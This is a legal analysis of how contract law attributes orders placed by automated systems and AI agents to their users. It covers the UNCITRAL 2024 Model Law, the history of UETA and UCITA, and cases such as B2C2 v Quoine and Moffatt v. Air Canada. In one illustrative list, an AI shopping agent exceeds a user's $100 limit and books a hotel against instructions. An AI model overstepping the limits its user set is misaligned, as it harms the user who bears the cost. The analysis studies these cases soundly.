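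Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without the "necessary" review or intervention of a person. Because of the word "necessary", a system still counts if somebody supervises it. The system may be "deterministic or non-deterministic". A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, like a stock computer that reorders paper whenever fewer than 20 boxes are left. A non-deterministic system produces results within a range of probabilities, so nobody can be sure of the result in a particular case. This wording covers AI systems, although the Model Law never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

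Unlike the Convention, the Model Law does not exclude consumers. UNCITRAL acknowledges in its guide that automated contracting is common in consumer sales, and under article 2 the Model Law does not override consumer protection law or any other law on the use of automated systems. A shopper should lose little in a country with strong consumer law, but where that law is weak, she could be subject to rules better suited to companies with framework agreements.

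Article 5 repeats the Convention's rule that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and extends the rule to later steps such as ending the contract. In the guide's example, an insurer's system rejects a claim. The policyholder cannot dismiss the rejection merely because no employee looked at it, but she can still contest it on other grounds.

Article 6 gives the same kind of protection to contracts written in computer code and to contracts whose terms depend on changing data, such as a market price. Because most people can't read code and the article leaves the meaning of such contracts to national law, the party whose engineers wrote the code has an advantage.

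### Attribution to the user

Article 7 supplies the attribution rule that the Convention left out. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a program's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

Suppose a bakery subscribes to an ordering assistant that a software company runs on its own servers, and the assistant orders flour from a mill. Under the Model Law, the order is the bakery's because the bakery uses the assistant to buy flour, even though it did not write the program and cannot inspect it. Earlier UN texts assumed that a company programmed or operated its own system, or had somebody do so on its behalf. The Model Law replaced that test because businesses increasingly use systems that other companies run.

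UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (2024) records that some delegates wanted article 7 to name the person with the "strongest link" to the action. Others warned against adding a new legal concept to the text, so the Commission moved the idea to the guide. The guide lists factors that a court might consider, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. These factors can favor different parties. For example, the software company controls most of the assistant's settings, while the bakery gets the flour. A court is still more likely to choose the bakery, because the guide expressly says that it does not matter who operates the system.

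The rule protects the mill, which can treat the order as its customer's without investigating the software. It also suits the software company, which stays outside the sale. The Model Law neither creates nor affects any claim the bakery may have against that company, so the bakery would have to rely on other law and its subscription contract, which the software company probably wrote.

The agreed procedure in article 7(1) can come from a framework contract between regular trading partners, or from the rules of an online platform that both sides have accepted. This freedom is sensible for trading partners, but the operator of a large marketplace writes the rules, and could use them to treat every order its own software places as the buyer's.

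Under article 7(3), a company cannot disown an order solely because its AI system did something that nobody foresaw. Article 7(4) leaves the consequences of attributing the order to the company, including who pays, to other law. A company may therefore have to accept that an order was its own and then argue that a mistake releases it.

The drafters dropped a companion article that would have pointed courts to a system's design and operation when deciding what its user should be taken to intend or know. Delegates objected that the parties seldom have that information, especially when somebody else runs the system, and preferred to leave the question to judges. The Model Law therefore offers little help in deciding whether a company has reason to know whatever its program has received, a question that UCITA and UETA also left open.

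### The dispute over article 8

Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers AI systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result, as well as programming errors, transmission faults and interference by outsiders.

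The idea came from a dissenting opinion in *B2C2 v Quoine*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's exchange, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at a rate far from the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. The majority held that it had no right to do so. The dissenting judge thought any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

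Delegates in 2024 disagreed about whether the article should exist at all. According to UNCITRAL's record, opponents wanted to delete it, saying it was unworkable and might upset basic principles of contract law. They also said a new rule would add little because businesses usually deal with unexpected actions in their own agreements. Supporters thought it would make the law more certain and increase confidence in automated systems. Another proposal was to keep the rule only in the guide.

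The Commission kept article 8 but put it in square brackets to mark it as optional. According to the record, it did so because various jurisdictions still did not accept the principle behind the article. Under a footnote, states may enact the article if they want a specific rule on unexpected actions. The draft before the Commission included a suggestion to replace the article with the sentence on unexpected outcomes, but the Commission adopted both and put that sentence in article 7.

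The Commission removed a draft instruction for courts to consider the information that the parties had about the system's design or operation, because users might not have that information or understand it. It also made the test more objective, since it is hard to say what a party expected when two machines are dealing with each other. Some delegates wanted to require a significant departure from what the user expected, or to ask what the parties could have foreseen, but the final text includes neither change. The guide does record the view that an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

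The opening words of article 8, "Unless otherwise agreed by the parties", were another late addition. They fit the argument that businesses already handle these problems by contract. UNCITRAL explains in the guide that the words respect the parties' freedom to allocate risk and encourage them to settle the matter in advance. For example, some algorithmic trading platforms have rules for reversing erroneous trades, and article 8 leaves those rules in place.

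Unless the parties agree otherwise, article 8 protects a company whose system malfunctions from a trading partner who noticed the error and took advantage of it. It does not protect the company if the partner had no reason to suspect an error, which is fair to the partner. The option to exclude article 8 mostly helps whoever writes the terms. A large supplier that expects to receive more faulty orders than it sends can exclude the article from its contracts with all customers, and small customers are unlikely to notice. Those customers could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which article 8(2) preserves, as far as national law and the contract allow. UETA gives individuals more protection, because no contract can remove their right to cancel a typing error.

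The first condition may also be hard for users of AI to meet. A company that knows its system is unpredictable will have trouble arguing that it could not reasonably have expected a strange result. The guide tells courts to consider the type of transaction and the parties' past practice, which helps with routine orders but much less with a new kind of deal.

### Disclosure and legal duties

The drafters considered requiring companies to disclose information about their automated systems, such as the identity of the party that deployed the system, the fact that a person was dealing with a machine, operating logs and malfunction reports. They decided against this requirement for much the same reason as in 2005, because they did not want different rules for contracts made with and without human involvement. Article 9 only preserves duties that exist in other laws.

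This choice favours companies that run automated systems and suppliers that want to keep their designs confidential. It also weakens article 8 in practice. A user may need the system's logs to show that he could not have expected an action, and the Model Law gives him no right to see them if another company holds them.

Article 10 is more demanding. It does not let a party escape the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system. If a shop's program charges an unlawful fee, the shop cannot blame the program. According to the guide, the same rule covers breach of contract, so a supplier is still responsible if its system fails to send the goods.

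An earlier version of the idea would have required a system's operator to make sure the system complied with the law. The drafters dropped that duty when they shifted their focus from operators, who may be third parties, to the parties to the contract. Article 10 helps customers by giving them somebody to hold responsible, but it places no new duty on the company that runs the software for the shop.

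### Uptake since 2024

In a note for the Commission's 2026 session, UNCITRAL (2026) described the uptake of its electronic commerce texts as uneven and named no country that had enacted the 2024 Model Law. It is too early to call this a failure, since legislatures often take years over such texts and the official guide came out only in 2025. The note mentions one project that could speed up adoption, the Commonwealth Secretariat's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which builds on the UNCITRAL texts and gives Commonwealth countries a single bill to implement them. A small country with few legislative drafters may find one bill much easier to work with than six separate texts.

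UNCITRAL is also combining its six texts, which date from 1996 to 2024. The draft in the May 2026 note contains the Convention's rules on website offers and typing errors, and the Model Law's rules on recognition, attribution and unexpected actions. Article 8 appears without its square brackets, although the note still describes it as optional. If the brackets stay off, countries that adopt the text will get Article 8 unless they remove it.

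The draft leaves open two choices that matter a good deal to weaker parties. The first is which provisions the parties may vary by agreement. The draft has a clause for this, but its list of provisions is blank, so it is undecided whether a seller could still use its terms to remove the right to withdraw a typing error. The second is whether to keep the Convention's exclusion of consumers. Without the exclusion, consumers in a country that adopted the text could use that right, unless the completed list let sellers remove it.

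The Commission discussed the draft at its session in New York from 29 June to 10 July 2026. ICLRC, a research centre that attended as an observer, reports in *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) that delegations supported further work. ICLRC thought it too early to settle the instrument's form and final scope. It also reports a view that UNCITRAL's planned work on digital platforms, payments and assets should not extend to consumer transactions. If the same view prevails in the consolidation, consumer transactions may remain excluded. UNCITRAL lists both the consolidation and automated contracting among the subjects the Commission decided to work on.

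ICLRC reports that the Commission asked its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and other expert organisations on model contract terms for automated contracting. Those terms may prove as important as the Model Law, because the parties' agreement overrides articles 7 and 8. Two medium-sized companies could adopt a neutral set without paying lawyers to write one. A marketplace with millions of users would not have to use them and would probably keep writing its own.

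## Why did UETA spread when UCITA stalled?

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) approved both acts at its July 1999 meeting. California became the first state to enact UETA that September, according to Thelen Reid's *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law*. Illinois became the 49th in June 2021. DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) names New York, which passed its own electronic signature law in 1999, as the only state without UETA. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA.

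| | UETA | UCITA |
|---|---|---|
| States by the end of 2000 | 23 | 2 |
| States today | 49 | 2 |
| States with laws to block it | 0 | 4 |
| Place in the federal E-SIGN Act | Named as a replacement for the federal rule | None |
| American Law Institute (ALI) | Not a sponsor | Withdrew in 1999 |

Often the same legislature accepted UETA and refused UCITA. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel 2000) lists the 23 states that adopted UETA early, including five of the six that had voted against UCITA at the ULC: Iowa, Minnesota, Nebraska, North Carolina and Utah. The list also includes Delaware, Hawaii, Maine and Oklahoma, where UCITA bills failed. These states clearly had no general objection to uniform laws or electronic commerce.

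### A narrower subject

Gabriel, a Louisiana commissioner who sat on UETA's drafting committee, reports that the individual provisions were easy to write once the committee had settled the dispute over scope. Two of the committee's models, a draft Illinois statute and a proposal from the Oklahoma Bankers Association, covered every writing and signature in state law. Some participants warned that such broad coverage would require each state to check all its statutes, and that lawyers and legislators would resist. Others thought that a law limited to contracts would leave doubts about related records. The committee took a middle course, modelled on the UN's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce.

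Many participants wanted to abolish the requirement that a notary witness certain signatures, which they thought was no longer useful. The committee decided that abolishing it was beyond its mandate and merely allowed notaries to sign electronically.

If a state requires a lender to give a borrower ten days' written notice before repossessing his car, UETA lets the lender email the notice, provided the borrower has agreed to deal electronically. It doesn't change the ten-day period or the penalty for ignoring it. UCITA, by contrast, set rules on warranties, damages, resale and terms shown only after payment, so nearly every section gave one side something at the other's expense.

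UETA did contain one new substantive right. Section 16 created "transferable records", the electronic equivalent of promissory notes that lenders can sell to one another. The idea came from the Oklahoma bankers' proposal, and opponents argued that it went beyond the committee's mandate. The committee kept it after what Gabriel calls "a long and spirited debate". The section applies only if the borrower expressly agrees, and that condition probably made it much easier to accept than UCITA's rules, which could apply to a customer through a standard form.

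### Who won changes

UETA had opponents too. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, urged states not to adopt the uniform version without changes in *The Need to Protect Consumers — Especially Low-Income Consumers — from UETA*. More than two-thirds of American households were not yet online. A borrower signing a paper loan form at a dealership might agree, without noticing, to receive every later notice by email. UETA's official comments suggest that a clause buried in a paper form would not be enough, but the statute itself contains no such rule. A borrower can therefore lose his car if a notice comes by email instead of on paper and he never sees it.

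Consumers Union won some of the protections it wanted in UETA. Its *E-Sign Study*, a comment to two federal agencies, describes how California's legislature took up a draft of the act in 1999, before the ULC had finished it, and Consumers Union proposed extra protections. The ULC added some of them to the uniform act, and others went only into California's version. UETA's sponsors would not accept the rest, so California exempted many of its consumer statutes from the act.

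Consumer advocates did much worse with UCITA. Hillebrand, a Consumers Union lawyer and an observer on two related drafting committees, concluded in *The Uniform Commercial Code Drafting Process* that the draft software article favoured licensors. Maryland later made changes for consumers, but they never reached the uniform text.

UETA's supporters gave up less by making concessions than UCITA's would have. An online bookshop loses nothing if California keeps foreclosure notices on paper, but a consumer exemption from UCITA would have removed the mass-market licences that publishers most wanted the act to cover. Both drafting committees met in public, so access alone does not explain the acts' different outcomes.

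### The pull of E-SIGN

On 30 June 2000 President Clinton signed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-SIGN. It gives electronic records and signatures legal force in interstate commerce and overrides state laws that require paper. But under section 7002 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a state may replace the main federal rule by enacting UETA as the ULC approved it in 1999. A state may instead write its own statute, provided it is consistent with E-SIGN and does not favour a particular technology.

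In November 1998, New Jersey's Law Revision Commission, which advises the legislature, recommended against redefining "writing" and "signature" across the whole statute book, the approach UETA took. It thought this overbroad and unnecessary. The commission reversed its advice in *The Federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000). It now wanted UETA passed before the federal law took effect on 1 October, mainly to keep Congress from dictating how state agencies handled electronic documents.

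E-SIGN cannot account for the early adoptions, however. FindLaw's *e-Contracts*, written shortly before the law took effect, already counts 22 UETA states. Some of them may have acted because they expected a federal law, since the House had passed a bill by the autumn of 1999. The federal act probably did more to persuade the other 27. It was still an argument for adoption several years later. In slides kept in an Alaska bill file for 2003–04, the law firm Goodwin Procter explained that a state could supersede the federal requirements by adopting the official text.

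States that already had their own law had little incentive to adopt UETA, as New York and Illinois show. Illinois kept its earlier statute for two decades after E-SIGN. New York has never needed UETA to make contracts between programs enforceable, because E-SIGN protects them when the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Consumers Union reports that some observers believe California's exemptions prompted Congress to act. If so, the first state to adopt UETA helped create the federal pressure on other states to adopt it without such exemptions.

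That pressure put consumer protections at risk. Under E-SIGN, a consumer must agree to electronic notices, or confirm her agreement, in a way that reasonably shows she can open them. Some notices stay on paper, including those about eviction, utility shut-off and the cancellation of health insurance. UETA has neither protection. Consumers Union thought Congress had not meant to let states remove these safeguards by enacting UETA, but conceded that E-SIGN's wording suggested they could. It asked legislatures to add a sentence preserving the safeguards.

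Congress gave UCITA no comparable help. No federal rule on software licences would apply if a state did nothing, so a legislature could let a UCITA bill fail without consequence.

### The missing endorsement

The ALI's withdrawal hurt UCITA by keeping it out of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) and letting opponents point to a respected body of lawyers that had declined to approve it. But UETA spread without the ALI as a sponsor, so the ULC could persuade states to adopt an act without the ALI's backing.

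The ALI's approval could not guarantee success either. In May 2001 its members approved amendments to Article 2, the UCC's chapter on sales of goods. Scott's *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* reports that the ULC rejected them that August by 89 votes to 53. That project had taken fourteen years and involved many of the same disputes between sellers and consumers as UCITA. The ALI's withdrawal from UCITA looks more like an early sign of the disagreement over the act's contents than a separate cause of its failure.

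### Private legislatures

Legal scholars had begun to study how organised interests influence uniform laws before either act existed. Patchel (1993), in *Interest Group Politics, Federalism, and the Uniform Law Process*, described how little consumers had been involved in drafting the UCC. Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, built a formal model of the ULC and the ALI, which they called private legislatures because their members debate and vote on laws without being elected.

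Schwartz and Scott concluded that private legislatures such as the ULC usually resist major reform and often write vague rules that leave much to judges. Precise rules tend to appear when one interest group dominates, because that group wants to lock in its gains rather than leave them to judges. Schwartz argues in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures* that competition between strong groups produces either vague standards or paralysis. Schwartz and Scott thought the ULC worked well on technical subjects, where people agree on the aims and nobody stands to win or lose much.

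UETA is close to the model's idea of a technical subject, apart from the dispute over notices. UCITA fits the model less well. Its detailed rules on clicks, late terms and disclaimers are what the model would predict for a project that publishers dominated. But by July 1999 state attorneys general, librarians and Federal Trade Commission staff had all objected, and the ULC still approved the act easily. If competing interests paralyzed the ULC, it should have shelved the act. The act stalled later, in the state legislatures, where insurers and manufacturers had their own lobbyists.

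Scott's later essay explains that stage better. He argues that the uniform-law process works when buyers may later be sellers, and deadlocks when one side always loses and prices do not adjust to compensate it. Razook made a similar point about software customers, who almost never license software to others.

Another law professor, Ted Janger, focused on the need for consensus. *Universal Proceduralism* (Janger, 2007) sums up advice he first gave in 1998: uniform laws should aim at procedural efficiency, rest on broad agreement and avoid questions with important distributional consequences. UETA's drafters mostly followed that advice, while UCITA's did not.

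*The Public Choice of Choice of Law in Software Transactions* (Janger 2000) examines a UCITA rule that applied the law of the publisher's home state when a contract for downloaded software did not choose a governing law. Janger correctly expected states with many customers and few publishers to resist this rule, which would endanger uniform adoption. He also feared that states would compete for publishers by passing ever friendlier laws, but none did after Virginia and Maryland. He proposed a mandatory national rule applying the law of the customer's state. Under that rule, Maryland could favour publishers only in dealings with Maryland customers.

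In *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, Mooney was sceptical of Schwartz and Scott's model. He largely agreed with two earlier critics, Peter Alces and David Frisch, who saw no evidence that reform-minded committee members represent interest groups. These members may simply want better law. Schwartz answered that no critic had offered a theory that predicted as well, although he and Scott admitted that their evidence was mostly anecdote and impression. The sceptics have a fair point about motives. UCITA's drafters could have sincerely believed in freedom of contract and still written the act publishers wanted.

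### The case for UCITA, and Boss's checklist

UCITA's defenders thought they had written a workable compromise and politics had defeated it. In a September 2000 statement to the Federal Trade Commission, Nimmer argued that the act mostly filled gaps in contracts and left fraud, consumer protection and intellectual property law in place. Without it, he wrote, software contracts fell under an unclear mixture of state common law and statutes written for goods, and that uncertainty was very costly. He added that no sector of the information industry opposed the act, but by then the drafters had excluded the film, press, music and telephone companies that had objected.

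Goldman agrees that the project was "ultimately doomed by politics", though he also blames its breadth. Some defenders took comfort in the fact that the UCC had spread despite strong early opposition. Razook thought the comparison misleading, because powerful commercial interests had supported the UCC, while many of their counterparts opposed UCITA.

The best evidence for UCITA's defenders, who blame politics for its stalling, dates from 2002. The ULC amended the act that summer to win over large customers, and by then it prohibited remote shut-off of a customer's software, which one of its most hated provisions had earlier allowed. Opposition hardly weakened. Concessions on individual clauses could no longer save the act, perhaps because opponents had stopped trusting its sponsors. But that distrust grew out of earlier drafts, in which the committee rejected most of the changes customers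 proposed, so it is hard to blame politics without also blaming the text.

Some people were recommending UCITA as a model for other countries. In *Taking UCITA on the Road* (2001), the law professor Amelia Boss answered both "yes" and "no". She agreed that contracts for information needed their own law, and that a comprehensive one would make electronic commerce more predictable. She also recommended the act as a "checklist" of issues for a lawyer drafting a licence or a legislator deciding what to tackle next. But she did not want other countries to enact it largely as written.

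Her verdict holds up well. UCITA's drafters covered matters that UETA left out, such as the duties of companies that sell online access and publishers' liability for wrong information. They also decided that for a contract term to be conspicuous to a program, it must be in a form that a reasonably configured program could react to. A legislator can take up the question of what is conspicuous to a program without copying UCITA's rules on disclaimers.

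### Did users gain?

UCITA's defeat left software licences to the courts, which often enforced them anyway. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM, put the listings on the internet and charged for access. The licence, which came inside the box and appeared on screen, allowed only non-commercial use. A federal appeals court enforced it, reasoning that he could have returned the product after reading the terms. A few years later, Razook found that courts mostly upheld software contracts in disputes over assent, quality and ownership.

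In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company bid $1.95 million too low because of a fault in the Timberline program it used to prepare the bid. Timberline already knew of the fault and had sent some other customers a newer version. Washington's Supreme Court enforced the licence's limit on damages, so the company could not recover its loss.

Courts also limited resale. Nimmer cites a federal appeals court ruling that a software licensee did not own its copy because the licence restricted its use too heavily. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), another court applied similar reasoning against a man who sold used design software on eBay. Publishers thus won in court much of the control over second-hand copies that UCITA would have given them by statute.

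Customers did win some cases. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users downloaded a free program by clicking a button and could see the licence terms only if they scrolled further down the page. The court refused to enforce the arbitration clause. UCITA might have led to the same result, since it too required an opportunity to review the terms.

Users seem to have gained less than UCITA's opponents had hoped. Business customers in most states kept the right under Article 2 to reject software for small failures to match the contract. Consumers avoided a detailed code that publishers could have cited in every dispute, but they also went without UCITA's refund for anyone who rejected terms disclosed after purchase, and its ban on remote shut-off. The main gain was probably that courts could still change their approach to online terms.

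### The ALI tries again

The ALI returned to the subject with its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, which its members approved in May 2009. Moringiello and Reynolds (2010), in *What's Software Got To Do with It?*, describe the project as partly a counterweight to UCITA, although UCITA was already "dead in the water" when work got under way. The Principles cover software but exclude digital media and databases, whose inclusion in UCITA had drawn many opponents. A provision becomes law only if a court adopts it in deciding a case, so the ALI did not need any legislature to pass the Principles.

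Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, the two law professors who drafted the text, explain section 3.05(b) in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, published in Communications of the ACM. Anyone who supplies software for payment warrants that it contains no material hidden defects known to the supplier at the time. A defect is material if it would amount to a material breach of the contract, and hidden if the customer would not have found it through any testing they did or should have done. The supplier cannot disclaim the warranty, but can avoid liability by disclosing the defect clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand it.

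Hillman and O'Rourke (2010) call this probably the most controversial of the Principles among software vendors. Vendors objected that it departed from current law and would increase litigation, and they wanted to be free to disclaim it. The drafters replied that it only restated existing duties of disclosure and good faith and the law on fraudulent concealment.

That reply understates the change. Kaner pointed out during the fight over UCITA that a seller who keeps quiet about a fault may not have committed fraud, and the builder in *Mortenson* lost even though Timberline knew of the fault. Under section 3.05(b), the builder would have had a much better claim unless its own testing should have revealed the fault. The drafters still have the stronger case on the merits, because disclosure costs vendors little. The vendors could object that the Principles, unlike Kaner's proposal, put no cap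 on what each mass-market customer could claim.

The Principles allow remote shut-off in some cases, although UCITA's 2002 text prohibited it. A vendor can never use it against a consumer or under a standard form for generally available software. In other cases, a vendor may use it only with a conspicuous contract term, notice, a chance for the customer to put things right, and a court order. Virginia's act still allows remote shut-off outside the mass market and does not require a court order.

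### What two acts can prove

UETA and UCITA are an unusually good pair to compare because the same organisation approved them at the same meeting. But they differed in scope, opponents, federal support and the ALI's role, so nobody can tell from the adoption totals whether UCITA would have spread if it had covered only software, or if E-SIGN had given states a reason to adopt it.

New Jersey's commission changed its advice and cited E-SIGN as the reason. California adopted UETA but exempted the consumer notices where electronic delivery could do the most harm. Both cases suggest that UETA's narrow scope made it easy to accept and that E-SIGN, the federal law, then secured its adoption. They are weaker evidence of the act's quality. UETA spread partly because its drafters left judges to decide the hardest question, which terms bind a customer who clicks.

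The contrast between UETA and UCITA does not prove that a uniform law must avoid taking sides. Article 2 of the UCC decides who bears the loss when goods are defective or arrive late, and every state except Louisiana enacted it.

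## Do rules written for simple programs fit AI agents?

UETA's drafters mostly had order pages and inventory computers in mind. An AI agent that buys something without checking with its user almost certainly meets the act's definition of an electronic agent. It is less clear that the drafters' reason for holding the user to the purchase still applies when the software chooses what to buy.

### What UETA's drafters foresaw

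An assistant that finds a pair of running shoes and pays for them fits UETA's definition if nobody reviews the order. If the assistant shows the user the basket first and she places the order, she makes the contract herself, and only the shop's side of the sale is automated. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that many shopping agents still stop for approval, partly because providers don't want customers to be able to undo sales.

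The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote in its official comment to the definition that electronic agents might come to operate "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the useful life of the act. The comment quotes a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, on computers that could "learn through experience", modify their own instructions and devise new ones. The Conference wrote that if this happened, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

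Today's AI agents partly match that description. Most do not alter their underlying model while they shop, but they do plan their own steps.

The comments can persuade courts but do not bind them, and the word "accordingly" could support two opposite results. A court could read the definition broadly, so that a program that learns is still an electronic agent and its user must honour the contract. But the same comment says people are responsible for their tools because a tool "has no independent volition of its own", so a court could instead release the user of a program that seems to have some. The law firm Proskauer notes that an AI tool might one day have enough autonomy to undercut the comment's reasoning.

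The broad reading looks much more likely. UETA was meant to validate automated deals, and according to its introduction, machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine". If users could get out of a deal whenever their software surprised them, sellers could not rely on any order from an AI agent.

### The view that existing law is enough

Some lawyers think the old statutes can already handle most of the problems AI agents raise. CodeX's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems*, a project page at Stanford's centre for legal technology, starts from the hypothesis that UETA and E-SIGN can "easily be leveraged" to deal with many of the crucial ones. Daniel Greenwood, who leads the project, also proposes a standard interface that would record whose agent took an action. These are a fellow's working assumptions, which Stanford does not endorse. The Future of Privacy Forum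 reads the text of UETA similarly and concludes that an AI agent can probably commit its user to a purchase.

Proskauer's examples of things going wrong are a good test of this view:

- A user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and the tool orders 101 two-packs of a food for Dalmatians.
- A user asks for shares in a company that is not public, and the tool invents a ticker symbol and buys whatever it belongs to.
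- A user sets a limit of $100 for running shoes, and the tool buys a £250 pair from Britain.
- A user wants a hotel near a conference in lower Manhattan, and the tool books a cheaper room in Queens.

In all four cases, UETA prevents the user from arguing that no contract exists merely because nobody reviewed the order. It has much less effect on whether she can get out of the contract, which depends mainly on the state's law of mistake and the terms of the sale.

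The Future of Privacy Forum points to UETA's right to cancel an order made in error. But that right protects people from their own mistakes on somebody else's system, and the shoe buyer made no mistake because her instruction was clear. The shop could also argue that the agent was her own program rather than somebody else's system. She might answer that the company that built the agent still runs it, but she wants to cancel a contract with the shop, whose site may have worked perfectly.

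Existing law therefore works well for deciding whether a contract can exist, but rather badly for handling errors in the buyer's own software. Courts could fill the gap through case law, but that would probably take years, and the rules might differ from state to state.

### An AI agent as a tool

Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, objects to how people use the word "agent". Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's forthcoming article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, and agrees with most of it. DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is not the legal agent of either. Software has no legal capacity or assets, and on this view its complexity does not affect its legal status.

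*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports this approach. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, although the airline's terms allowed no such refund. The airline argued that the chatbot had its own legal identity and was responsible for what it told people. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. The case is useful against companies that blame their software, but less useful for questions about purchases, because it concerned wrong information and not an order placed by a program.

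DeMott thinks some parts of agency law could still help. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person must honour a deal if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that her agent had authority to make it. A company that presents an AI agent to the public could be liable in the same way. Mik doubts that the doctrine is needed, since the user of a tool is responsible anyway. She also doubts that it would fit, because a customer who talks to a shopping bot on Amazon's site probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon itself, not with an agent acting for it.

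Treating the software as a tool can be harsher on users than agency law would be. If a human assistant with a $100 limit bought the £250 shoes, his employer would usually owe the shop nothing unless her conduct suggested that he had more authority. The assistant might have to pay for them himself. If an AI agent is treated as a tool, its user has no such defence, because a tool has no authority to exceed. This benefits sellers, who can fairly argue that a shop cannot see what the user told her software.

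Other scholars see more use in agency law. Kolt uses it as a framework for identifying the problems that AI agents create, such as an agent that does not serve its user's interests. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can attribute an AI system's acts to people without making the system a legal person. They accept that intention may no longer be exclusively human as a matter of law, whereas UETA's drafters found the intention in how people program and use the software. The disagreement is narrower in practice, since nearly everyone discussed here wants a person or company to be responsible for the software.

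Desai and Riedl argue that ordinary software engineering, especially the division of work between a user's device and a server, addresses some of agency law's concerns and perhaps constrains an AI agent more strongly than the law constrains a human one. For instance, a payment server can refuse any charge above $100, whatever the agent tries to do. That would have prevented the shoe purchase but not the booking in Queens, where the user set no limit that a server could check.

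### When a program interprets an instruction

The car maker's reordering computer follows an instruction to send a particular order when stock falls below a set level. *AI Agents are not ready*, a preprint on delegation to AI, describes AI agents as accepting a goal instead of a single operation and breaking that goal into tasks. A manager might write "keep the workshop supplied and don't overspend", leaving the agent to determine what counts as overspending.

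This change causes the most trouble for the rule on intention. UETA's drafters traced intention to the programming and use of the machine, which works when one company both sets up and uses its system. Proskauer observes that this seems to assume the same intention at both stages. With an AI agent, one company programs it and an unrelated party uses it, and neither may have intended the order. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a proposal on liability for accidents and other harms, addresses cases where the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm and the developer may not have foreseen them. It distinguishes between the user employing the system purely as a tool, the two planning together, and the system drifting off on its own. A contract court might find the same distinction useful, because a user who approved the plan has a weak claim to have been surprised by the order.

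#### Whose knowledge counts?

In *B2C2 v Quoine* (2020), a Singapore court considered cryptocurrency trades made by a program simpler than an AI agent. B2C2's software had sold at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine, which ran the exchange, argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 could not keep the benefit. A program cannot know that somebody has made a mistake, so the court had to decide which person's knowledge mattered. The majority chose the programmer's, because the software was deterministic and did only what he had written. He had not known that anyone would trade at such a price by mistake, so the trades stood.

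Gilbert + Tobin notes that Quoine and Air Canada both wanted the court to treat a program as more than a tool, but for opposite purposes. Quoine wanted to attribute the program's knowledge to the company using it, while Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer.

The majority's method is hard to apply to a system built on a language model. The engineers who trained it wrote no rule about prices, and their company has probably never heard of the trade. A court could look instead at the person who gave the system its instructions. But she may have typed one sentence and left the system to run unattended, in which case the court will nearly always find that nobody had the relevant knowledge.

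Under agency law, a principal has notice of facts her agent knows if they are material to the agent's duties. DeMott writes that applying this rule to AI agents could "simplify litigation", because outsiders find it hard to prove what a company knew. Mik urges caution because the rule assumes knowledge in a human brain, and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows" from the numbers that make it up.

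Mik's objection is strong for the general information a model absorbed in training but weaker for what it received during the job. If a mother tells a shop's chatbot that her daughter is allergic to nuts, and the chatbot recommends a cake with almonds, the conversation log shows that the shop's system received the warning. It seems fair to treat the shop as if an employee had heard it, and doing so doesn't require examining the model's internals. The same rule would count against buyers, so a user whose agent opened a page marked "refurbished" could not easily complain that nobody had told her.

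#### Reason to know

In 1999, the "reason to know" test gave buyers almost no help because a fixed order page could not detect their mistakes. A seller's AI agent that reads the delivery address and past orders might well flag an order for 101 two-packs of dog food to a one-bedroom flat as a possible mistake.

A judge could ask what a reasonable system in the seller's trade would have detected. UCITA used a similar test, based on what a "reasonably configured" program could react to. This test would not reward a seller for running crude software, since the quality of the seller's own program would not matter. But it would hold small shops to the standard of the most advanced retailers unless judges chose the comparison systems carefully.

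The change also affects conditions that customers type. UCITA let a seller ignore a customer's typed note about returning goods within 60 days, because the site's program could not react to it. If a shop has an assistant that answers questions and discusses prices, customers can reasonably think it will react to such a note, and its reply may count as agreeing to the 60 days. UETA has no equivalent rule, but ordinary contract law should lead to a similar result, since a reasonable customer would believe the reply.

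#### Terms that software can read

UCITA's rule on when a program has had a chance to review terms would favour sellers more now than it did in 2000. Ordinary purchasing programs at the time could not react to terms written in prose, but a language model can read a page of them in seconds. If courts outside Virginia and Maryland borrowed the rule, nearly any readable term would count as available for review.

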